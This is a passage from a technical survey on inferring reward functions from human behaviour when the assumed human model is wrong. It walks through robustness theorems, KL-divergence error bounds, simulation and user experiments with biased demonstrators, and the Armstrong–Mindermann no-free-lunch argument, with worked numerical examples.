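- If f were the true process, every reward function that fitted the data would be close enough to the true one.
- g never produces a policy that is impossible under f.
- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are close enough to each other.

The definition assumes unlimited data, so it concerns errors that more observation won't remove. It doesn't specify what "close enough" means, and Skalse and Abate use two standards. The weaker requires both reward functions to have the same best policies in the given environment. The stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

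Their main tool is a lemma. Provided that f meets the second condition, it tolerates g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R))

for some transformation t that only ever changes a reward function into one that is close enough to it. The person must behave exactly as a model person would with a different but equivalent reward function.

To prove this, first suppose g(R) = f(t(R)), where t(R) is equivalent to R. An observer using f finds t(R) or something equivalent to it, and so finds something equivalent to R. Conversely, suppose f tolerates g. For each R, some reward function gives the policy g(R) under f, and by the fourth condition that reward function is close enough to R. Defining t(R) as this reward function gives g(R) = f(t(R)).

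The careless person behaves like someone who fits the model with all rewards 0.3 times as large, which changes no ranking. The impulsive person behaves like someone who fits the model with a reward for cake that is 2 higher, which reverses the order of salad and cake. The impulse would not reverse the order if salad were better by 3, but robustness requires the inference to work whatever the true rewards are.

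Applying the lemma to the standard models gives the following results.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated when only the best policies must be right | Errors tolerated when the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Noisy-rational, action-value version | Any process that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely | A wrong β only |
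| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

The middle row strongly supports part of the design reading. The best policy can be found even when the noise isn't exponential. The noise can follow Thurstone's normal curve or spread all mistakes evenly over the worse options, and the size of the errors can vary between situations. The requirement that every action have some chance of being chosen is mostly technical, since a sensible algorithm will treat an action it never sees as very unlikely.

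Near-duplicate options can break the condition that the best action must be the most likely one, even without any impulse. If a commuter who slightly prefers the bus takes it 55% of the time, but splits those trips equally between a red bus and a blue one, each bus is chosen 27.5% of the time and the car, at 45%, is the most likely single choice.

An observer can also draw the wrong conclusion by assuming one version of the noisy-rational model when the person follows another. Suppose going left leads to a single exit worth 1, and going right leads to a room with ten exits worth 0 each, so going left is better. In the maximum causal entropy model with β at 1, the room on the right has a soft value of ln 10, or about 2.3, because it offers more options. A person who follows that model goes right 79% of the time. An observer who uses the action-value version would conclude from those choices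 that going right is better by 1.3.

Meeting the stricter standard is much harder. A wrong β is harmless only if the person's real β is the same in every situation. Suppose someone chooses lunch with a β of 0.3 and transport with a β of 1. They value salad 1 above cake and cycling 0.5 above driving. An observer who assumes a β of 1 throughout infers gaps of 0.3 and 0.5. The observer still correctly picks salad and cycling as the best plan. But if the person can have only one of the two, the observer will choose cycling with cake, which is worth 0.5 less to them than driving with salad.

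The assumption of perfect optimality performs worst. It cannot recover the ranking even when it is true, because perfect behaviour shows only which actions are best, not how bad the others are. It can recover the best policies if the person takes every optimal action with some probability, but then it tolerates no misspecification. Skalse and Abate conclude that the action-value model is substantially more robust than optimality, with maximum causal entropy somewhere in between.

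### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

An observer also has to assume how far ahead the person looks and how they think the world works. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate no error in either assumption, even when the observer only needs to get the best policies right. They prove that if potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in a behavioural model, an observer who uses that model with the wrong discount factor can get the best policy wrong in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They prove a similar theorem for wrong transition probabilities. They call the discounting result surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

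For example, suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.99 is offered a loan that gives them 100 now and costs them 100.5 one step later. The loan is worth 100 − 0.99 × 100.5 to them, or about 0.5, so with β at 1 they accept it 62% of the time. An observer who assumes no discounting infers that the two payments add up to 0.5, which fits a gain of 100 followed by a cost of 99.5 and a cost of 100 followed by a gain of 100.5 equally well. If the observer settles on the cost followed by the gain, and builds a machine that applies the correct discount factor of 0.99 to those payments, the machine values the loan at about −0.5 and refuses it on the person's behalf.

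An error of 0.01 in the discount factor reverses the decision because each payment is about 200 times the net value of the deal. Potential shaping allows the observer to add payments of any size now and subtract them later, but if the discount factor is slightly wrong, a fraction of each payment does not cancel.

Knowing more about the rewards can prevent this. If a person cares about only one transition, such as reaching a goal, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so an error in it does no harm. Restricting the rewards removes some of the cases in which the inference could fail, but Skalse and Abate show that it doesn't generally make a model robust to new kinds of error in any interesting sense.

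In these theorems, an inferred reward function is either right or wrong. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct discount factors would give nearly correct rankings, but left the question for later. They later measured the distance between reward functions and found that, with unrestricted rewards, even a very small error in the discount factor can produce a large error in the inferred reward, for the same reason as in the loan example.

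A small change in behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference when a person's choices are split almost evenly. Someone who chooses salad 50.25% of the time is almost impossible to tell apart from someone who chooses it 49.75% of the time, but an observer using the noisy-rational model would infer that they have opposite preferences. If the gap in reward is tiny, the mistake matters little. If the first person is very careless and the second has a strong preference that an impulse almost exactly cancels, the observer may be badly wrong about the second person.

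### How the size of the error carries over

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, look for a bound on the error in the inferred reward. They represent the reward by parameters θ and set aside the ambiguities described above by assuming that a correct model of the person would identify θ uniquely. The observer infers the parameters that make the data most probable under the assumed model, and the error is the squared distance between these and the true parameters.

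The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the error in the model. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under the model, with each action weighted by its true probability. It is zero if the model is exactly right.

Their negative result, Theorem 2, applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any data set, assumed model and positive limit on the divergence, however small, some possible person stays within the limit in every state and for every reward, but has a squared reward error more than half the largest possible. The observed actions also have the highest probability density for this person.

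The proof works by construction. In the simplest example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter decides whether low or high numbers are better. The observer sees one action, at 1, and infers that the person likes high numbers. The person actually likes low numbers, but is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny window around 1. The window can be so narrow that this hardly affects the divergence.

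The region can also be so narrow that the person almost never acts inside it. At a width of 10⁻¹⁵, the probability that they do is about one in a million. The theorem relies on a peculiar person chosen to fit data already collected, and Hong and colleagues say that such an adversarial case is unlikely in practice. The result rules out a guarantee based on the divergence alone, but it gives little reason to expect a disaster with ordinary people.

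Theorem 3 is the positive result. It assumes that the logarithm of the probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, both for the true person and for the assumed model. This means that the curve bends downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere, so the fit has a single peak and gets clearly worse on either side of it. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

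(2/c) × KL divergence,

where the divergence covers only the true reward and the states that the person visits.

With unlimited data, the average fit of the true parameters falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred parameters fit at least as well as the true ones, so the difference in fit between them is no larger than the divergence. The curvature then limits how far apart the two sets of parameters can be, which gives the bound. This argument requires only that the assumed model have the right curvature.

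The two people at the lunch counter illustrate the uses and limits of the bound. Suppose θ, the value of salad minus the value of cake, is really 1, and the observer knows that it lies between −1 and 1. The observer assumes that β is 1, which makes c about 0.197.

| | Careless, β = 0.3 | Impulse of 2 towards cake |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses salad | 57% | 27% |
| Inferred θ (true value 1) | 0.3 | −1 |
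| KL divergence | 0.057 | 0.462 |
| Bound on squared error | 0.58 | 4.7 |
| Actual squared error | 0.49 | 4 |

The bound holds for both people and is fairly tight. For the careless person it is below 1, so the inferred θ must be less than 1 away from the true value and can't be negative, which guarantees the right order. For the impulsive person the bound guarantees nothing, since the largest squared error possible in this range is 4. If the impulse added only 0.5 to the cake, the bound would be 0.28 and would again guarantee the right order.

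Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs about the dynamics. For discounting, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward at one step, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. The limit on rewards rules out the unlimited payments that cause the worst cases in Skalse and Abate's theory, and assuming a unique θ removes the freedom to shift reward between now and later. But the bound can still be very loose. With five actions and rewards of at most 1, discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51 give a bound of about 0.41. Factors of 0.98 and 0.99 give 500, which is far too large to be of any use.

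The assumption about curvature can also fail in ordinary tasks, because planning can give the fit more than one peak even when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is the best action only if θ is below 4 or above 6. Seeing the demonstrator move up is then evidence for both low and high values of θ, so the fit can have two peaks, and an observer with a slightly wrong model may choose the wrong one. In their simulations and a small study with human players, however, better models of the demonstrator went with smaller errors in the inferred reward.

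Even where the bound applies, it limits the error in the inferred reward, not the loss from acting on it. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small disagreements between the true and inferred rewards, so nobody can bound how badly a machine will do without knowing where it will act. An error within the bound may also reverse some of a person's inferred preferences while leaving others correct. With an impulse of 0.5 towards cake, the observer still correctly infers a preference for salad when salad is better by 1, but wrongly infers a preference for cake when salad is better by only 0.2.

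## Experiments on the cost of assuming the wrong human model

To measure how much error a wrong model of people causes, researchers need to know a person's true reward function, so they usually simulate the person. They choose a reward function and a bias, calculate how a person with both would behave, and give that behaviour to a learner that assumes a different model. They can then compare the inferred reward with the true one.

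In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain why they didn't recruit people. An experimenter can't choose which biases a participant has, and has no independent record of what the participant wants. Asking participants to state their reward functions wouldn't provide a reliable record, because an experimenter who misunderstood the biases behind the answers would never find out.

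The experiments below, from 2019 to 2022, used small artificial worlds and simple games. None involved feedback on a language model's responses, so they are only indirect evidence about how chatbots learn from comparisons.

### Biased behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour

A perfect planner values a state by adding the immediate reward of the best action to the discounted value of whatever follows. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time, and each change produced a different bias. For instance, looking only a few steps ahead makes the planner myopic, and inflating the probability of good outcomes makes it optimistic. Replacing the best action with a weighted mixture of actions makes it noisily rational.

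Chan and colleagues tested these biases in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. The learner assigned probabilities to 64 candidate reward functions based on up to 30 steps of behaviour, and it was given the simulated person's exact bias. They scored it by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward function. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to all 64 would score 4.16.

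For every bias except a version of prospect theory, some strength of the bias gave a lower log loss than perfect planning. One level of optimism worked best, followed by a tendency to underestimate one's control over events and then noisy rationality with a β of 10. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The statistical test also used the best setting of each bias, so the result shows what biased behaviour can reveal rather than what it usually does.

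This is because perfect behaviour is often the same under many reward functions. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated driver who wants to merge into a lane containing two other cars. The learner has to work out which of four possible weights the driver gives to keeping to a target speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the cars whatever the weight. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges there, unless the weight is high, in which case they go off the road to overtake the front car.

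| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred reward to true reward | Return from acting on inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing at random among the four answers gives a log loss of 1.386, so the learner got almost no information from the driver who planned furthest ahead. The scores in the last two columns, where 1 is the best possible, come from a different inference method. Chan and colleagues started that method from the true reward to keep it from getting stuck, so these scores are probably too favorable.

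Noisy choices have an advantage over perfect choices because they reveal how strong a preference is. For example, how often a film viewer picks a comedy over a thriller shows how much they prefer thrillers.

### When the usual model does worse than guessing

Chan and colleagues then made the learner assume that every simulated person was noisily rational with a β of 10. Inference became so much worse that the learner would sometimes have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. Assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases did when the learner knew about them. The same thing happened in the driving task.

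One of their examples takes place on a small icy grid with a reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person goes to the bottom. A noisy-rational person would do this only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one, so the learner concludes that the top reward can't be very large. But this person looks at most four steps ahead, and the top reward is further away than that, so they would have gone to the bottom however large the top reward was.

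Suppose the learner knows that the near reward is 1 and thinks the far one is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, when it is really 4. If the learner assumes a β of 10, seeing one trip to the near reward lowers the probability it gives the true value from 20% to about 6 in 100 trillion. Its log loss rises from 1.6 to 30.4, and further trips to the near reward would make the learner even more confident that the far reward is not 4.

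In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even treating a person with a short planning horizon as someone who discounted the future steeply was a clear improvement. An engineer may therefore only need to know that people are short-sighted in a particular task, not how short-sighted they are. But learning people's biases from their behaviour raises its own problems.

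### What adjusting β can repair

With a β of 10, the noisy-rational model expects people to make few mistakes, so it might have done better in these tests with a lower value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, examined how much the choice of β matters. Their simulated people moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and the reward function gave each of four colours a value. The four values always had the same overall size, which fixed the reward scale and so gave β a definite meaning.

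In the fitted method's calibration stage, the simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, and the learner chose the β that best explained this feedback. It then used this β to infer a new reward function from five more pieces of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues compared the fitted method with a default method that set β to 1 and with a method that used the true model of the person. They measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function, on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 is as bad as acting at random.

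When the simulated people were noisily rational, the fitted method did about as well as the true model. The default method did much worse if the true β was well below 1 but only slightly worse if it was above 1, so overestimating β was much more harmful than underestimating it.

If the learner assumes too high a β, a single mistake by the person can nearly rule out the true reward function, much as it does under hard constraints. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is among those that fit best at any assumed β, so a low β only makes the learner less confident. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to choose a low β when they can't estimate it well.

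This advice is less safe when the learner chooses which kind of feedback to ask for. In another simulation, people were very unreliable when demonstrating a task (β = 0.1) but very reliable when comparing two finished attempts (β = 10). A learner that assumed a β of 1 for both overestimated the value of demonstrations and underestimated the value of comparisons, so it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. It did considerably better when it used the right values to choose its questions.

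Ghosal and colleagues also gave their simulated people some of the biases Chan and colleagues defined. Fitting β lowered regret for people who were myopic and for people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. When people had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with the true model. These averages have standard errors of about 0.1, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 could easily be chance. Fitting β didn't lower regret for people who were optimistic.

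Part of the reason seems to be that a β measured on one task suits another task better for myopic people than for optimistic people. The best-fitting β for myopic people was much the same whatever their reward function. It varied more for optimistic people, and when their optimism was extreme, no candidate reward function explained their behaviour well under any β.

When people were extremely myopic, the noisy-rational model described their behaviour closely and the fitted β was stable. The learner still did worse than with the true model, because almost every candidate reward function fitted equally well. The model was therefore adequate as a description of these people's behaviour, but not for an engineer trying to find out what they wanted.

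### A test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven volunteers. The screen showed the points for each colour, so the true reward function was known. Each volunteer gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The learner fitted β on four of the reward functions and then tried to infer the fifth.

Demonstrations were deliberately difficult. The game ran at six steps a second, and a player who didn't press a key in time kept sliding in the same direction. People could take as long as they liked to make comparisons.

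Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which the volunteers answered almost perfectly. The improvement was largest when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). These p-values may be unreliable because only seven people contributed five trials each, particularly if the tests treated all 35 trials as independent.

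The volunteers were also pursuing points that somebody else had assigned. Knowing the reward function in advance made it possible to calibrate β, but Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may be difficult in other settings. A β measured while people chase coloured tiles might predict poorly how reliably they choose a flat or a doctor, where nobody can supply the reward function in advance.

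### Small errors and gradual improvement

Hong and colleagues got more encouraging results. They tested whether the inferred reward steadily improves as the assumed model gets closer to the real person, as their theorem predicts under its curvature condition. Their simulations start with a person who fits the assumed model exactly, then gradually increase the person's bias.

In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could go to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, with lava in the way. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of these people underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too steeply. The learner assumed neither bias and had to estimate the value of the goal.

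As the bias grew, both the divergence between assumed and actual behaviour and the squared error in the estimate increased. No small divergence caused a very large error. In one of the grids, the same false belief about slipping led to a much larger error than in the others, but it also changed the person's behaviour more. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the error than the size of the false belief.

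Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how a simulated pilot flew. The pilots either misjudged the strength of their thrusters or were still learning to play.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten real players and trained a neural network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used the network as the true human and gave the learner a human model that mixed this network with a nearly perfect pilot. The more weight the mixture put on the human network, the more accurately the learner located the landing pad.

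The error was unsurprisingly small at the end of this process, because the learner's model was then the same network that had produced the data. The more useful finding is that the error fell steadily before that, without sudden jumps. But the learner had to find only one number, and the network imitated the pooled games of ten people. Pooling may hide differences between them.

These results are compatible with the much more pessimistic results from Chan and colleagues. If the error in the reward grows with the error in the model, a very wrong model can lead to a very wrong reward. For example, someone who can't see the larger reward at all behaves very differently from a noisy-rational person with a β of 10.

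### Mistakes about which options people had

A learner with a realistic model of people's errors can still be wrong about which options people were choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches their eye. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the shelf, but the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

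To measure the effect of such mistakes, Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing four gridworlds that contained lava. Each simulated person took the best route on their own list, while the robot interpreted the choice using a different list. The table gives the average regret over 24 trials of each kind. Regret is the loss compared with a robot that used the right list, so it is negative when a mistake helps.

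| Did the person have the best route? | Routes on the robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's routes and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's routes and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's routes and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's routes and others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row because the robot usually ended up with an equally good plan. A few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7, raised the average in the last row to 2.059. That average is very imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.3, because regret varied so much.

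In the disasters, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose someone has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the person seems to have picked the worst one, so the robot concludes that they like lava and long journeys. A lower β would make the robot less sure of this conclusion but would not reverse it.

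The averages in the first two rows are also near zero for a simple reason. If the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the two lists turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. The gains and losses don't cancel this way when a designer's mistakes all go in the same direction, as they would if robots routinely assumed that people had noticed everything on the shelf.

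Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since the disasters happen only when the person considers routes that are missing from the robot's list. But the peanut mistake happens because the robot's list is too long. In another of their simulations, the person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the journey and never considered a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. The robot assumed that the person had rejected this route, and its regret was 0.666. A long list makes the worst errors less likely, but it also leads the robot to infer that people didn't want options they had simply overlooked.

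### When the less accurate assumption is safer

People sometimes act differently when they know a machine is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call someone literal if they only pursue the reward, and pedagogic if they also try to show the learner what the reward is.

In one example, a robot must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes that the person is literal, it becomes 67% confident that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it becomes certain. That certainty is unjustified if the person is literal. If the person is teaching, a robot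 that assumes a literal person reaches the right conclusion with too little confidence.

Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof assumes that the robot makes the best possible use of its model and that people who try to teach don't make things worse. A literal robot therefore does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, and no robot does better with a literal person than the literal robot does.

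The data for testing this came from an earlier experiment with 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others also received a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them, and this second group often visited several safe colours or went round in loops to show that a tile was harmless.

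Milli and Dragan measured how often the robot's best guess of the reward was right. As the proof predicts, treating literal people as teachers was significantly worse than treating teachers as literal. More surprisingly, the literal robot, which used the action-value version of the noisy-rational model, did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach, although this difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' behaviour better but was no better for working out the reward.

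One reason may be that people don't all teach in the same way. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal one for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which the other 30% were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways as well. A mixture of the two models predicted behaviour much better than either alone, but giving it to the robot didn't improve the robot's guesses.

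They also construct a small example to show that better predictions can lead to worse inferences. Put in terms of hikers, three people want views and six want solitude. Of those who want views, two take the ridge and one takes the valley. Of those who want solitude, two take the valley and four take the forest, so two of the three hikers in the valley want solitude. A model that reproduces these shares exactly but assumes both motives are equally common gives even odds on the motive of anyone in the valley. Under the same assumption, a model that wrongly expects two thirds of the solitude-seekers to take the valley gives the correct odds, 2 to 1 that such a hiker wants solitude.

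The less accurate model does better here because its error offsets another error, the observer's ignorance that solitude-seekers are twice as common in the group. If the observer knew this, the accurate model would do better, but designers rarely know how common different preferences are. A model can also gain predictive accuracy in ways unrelated to the reward, for instance by capturing a habit of keeping to the left that everyone shares.

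### What the different measures count

The studies also seem to disagree because they measure different things. The earlier example of the person who sees only the near reward looks different on each measure. The near reward is worth 1 and the far one is really worth 4. The learner sees the person make a single trip to the near reward, then sends a machine to whichever reward it expects to be larger, without taking the journey into account.

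| Assumed β | Log loss | Estimate of far reward | Squared error | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inference | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.95 | 9.3 | 3 |
| 10 | 30.4 | 0.33 | 13.4 | 3 |

Chan and colleagues used log loss, which severely penalises misplaced confidence and so makes a β of 10 look far worse than a β of 1. The two have equal regret, because the machine goes to the wrong place in both cases. A β of 0.1 scores slightly worse than no inference on both log loss and squared error but does no harm in practice.

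The experiments also show that a more accurate inferred reward did not always lead to better performance. In the driving task, planning three steps ahead gave the most accurate reward function, but planning five steps ahead gave the highest return. Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating β increased the squared error in the inferred reward but barely changed regret.

Regret also depends on the environment in which it is measured. Freedman and colleagues tested each inferred reward function in the same gridworld where the person had demonstrated the route, so their regret figures can leave out errors that would matter in a new environment.

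All of these measures require the true reward function, which the experimenters knew because they had programmed it into a simulated person or assigned it to a real one. An engineer whose system learns what people themselves want can check how well a model predicts their next choice, but cannot directly calculate the regret. The pedagogic model would have done better on this check than the literal one, although it was no better at finding the reward.

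## The no-free-lunch argument about preferences and rationality

In the experiments just described, the learner always started with a model of the person, right or wrong. It could instead infer the person's biases and reward function together from a large record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no record is large enough for this without added assumptions about what counts as rational.

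### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, including any errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π when p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's action in every possible situation, so that the problem can't be due to a shortage of data.

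Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner produces π from R. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore puts no limit on what the reward function might be.

All the pairs in this table produce the choices of the person from earlier, who picks A 73% of the time and B 27%. (Armstrong and Mindermann work with policies that contain no randomness, but they note that their setting also covers pseudo-random ones.)

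| Planner | Reward function | What to give the person |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational, β = 1 | A is better by 1 | A |
| Noisy-rational formula with β = −1 | B is better by 1 | B |
| β = 1, plus an impulse of 2 towards A | B is better by 1 | B |
| Outputs 73% and 27% whatever the rewards | A and B are equally good | Either |

The second row looks absurd because it describes somebody who tends to choose whatever is worse for them. The third row describes the person at the lunch counter, with cake as A and salad as B.

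### Why more behaviour does not help

Potential shaping also leaves the reward undetermined, but an observer who knows the planner can narrow down the possibilities by watching the person in an environment with different dynamics. If the planner is unknown, such observations can't rule out a planner that negates every reward function and then plans as the person does. Paired with the negative of the person's reward function, this planner predicts the same behaviour in every environment as the person's actual planner and reward function.

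Bayes' rule doesn't help either. Two compatible pairs give the observed behaviour the same probability, so the odds between them never change. If the observer starts out thinking that the first row of the table is 99 times as likely as the second, they will think the same after a million choices. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of a policy given a reward function as

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

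where the sum runs over planners. The left side has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the prior over planners. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts demonstrations with interactive feedback and cites the result as a difficulty for learning from demonstrations. But answering a comparison question is also behaviour, so Theorem 1 applies to annotators too. An annotator who picks a response may prefer it, or may prefer the other one and have a planner that picks the worse option. Feedback is easier to learn from than demonstrations only if the designer is more confident about how people answer questions than about how they perform tasks.

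### How much a machine could lose

A machine that doesn't know the reward function might try to act so that it can't go badly wrong. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of a policy π under a reward function R, compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and co-workers published in 2017:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible.

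Among the possible reward functions, one has the largest gap, M, between its best and worst policies. Negating every reward swaps those two policies, so a policy that falls short of the best by x under the original rewards falls short by M − x under the negated ones. The two shortfalls add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

Suppose a machine has to choose A or B for somebody, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Always choosing A could lose 2, the largest possible loss, while tossing a coin loses at most 1 on average, half the maximum. The bound describes the worst case over all reward functions. If there is good reason to think that the negated rewards are unlikely, the machine's expected loss can be much lower.

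### Why simplicity works for predictions

"No free lunch" originally referred to theorems about search and prediction. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version for sorting items into classes. If there are two classes and every possible way of sorting the items is equally likely, any algorithm will get half of the unseen items wrong on average. They object to the premise that every sorting is equally likely, because it would mean that after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

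Lattimore and Hutter's remedy is to treat simple patterns as more probable. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A very short program can output a million ones in a row, but a record of a million coin tosses probably needs a program of about a million bits. With this prior, some algorithm gets fewer than half of the unseen items wrong. They call that result "extremely weak", but they also describe an algorithm that does well on structured problems if the training examples are well chosen.

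Two compatible planner-reward pairs make the same predictions about everything the person will ever do, so the person's actions can never show that one pair is wrong. By contrast, two sorting rules that agree on the training examples can sort the next item differently, and then one of them turns out to be wrong. An observer can still prefer the simpler planner-reward pair, but this will never improve predictions of the person's actions.

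### Simple pairs that are useless

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong pairs. They construct three "degenerate" ones, all compatible with π:

- A planner that always outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
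- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Under the first pair, the person wants nothing. Under the second, they are perfectly rational, so they wanted to do everything they did, even miss a turn on the way home. Under the third, everything they do is a mistake.

These degenerate pairs are simple because adding a few instructions to the shortest program for any compatible pair produces each one. The first instruction applies the planner to the reward function to get π, and the rest build the degenerate pair from π. If the added instructions take at most c bits in total, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. For instance, if the simplest pair takes a million bits and the instructions take 200, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits.

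The same reasoning applies to the planner that reverses the sign of rewards. Adding two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward, turns a sensible account of what somebody wants into its exact opposite, so the two accounts have nearly the same complexity.

Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. The first degenerate pair runs about as fast as π, and so do the other two if the planner can read the source code of the reward function. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, also fails, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other bad pairs to meet that requirement, such as one that uses the first degenerate pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

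Machine learning usually favours simpler models through regularisation, which penalises complicated ones during training. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to other forms of regularisation. He still takes the proof as a sign that those other forms would fail too.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

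Theorem 1 needs no conditions. The results about simplicity hold for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a c-reasonable language, a programming language in which the conversions just described add at most c bits. The stronger claim in their title also requires sensible pairs to be more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that this is true and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. A sensible pair is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, which nobody has managed to formalise.

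One argument is that human biases are detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 what was rational in a puzzle about gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to a sensible pair.

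The argument from detail is weaker than it looks, because the conjecture compares the sensible pair with the simplest compatible pair, which must also reproduce how much people overpay for chocolate and for wine. If behaviour does come from something like wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program that generates it might work the same way. The variation in judgements is better evidence, because it suggests that something other than behaviour determines where to draw the line between wants and errors. But specifying that line might not take much information, since picking one way of drawing it out of a thousand takes only about ten bits.

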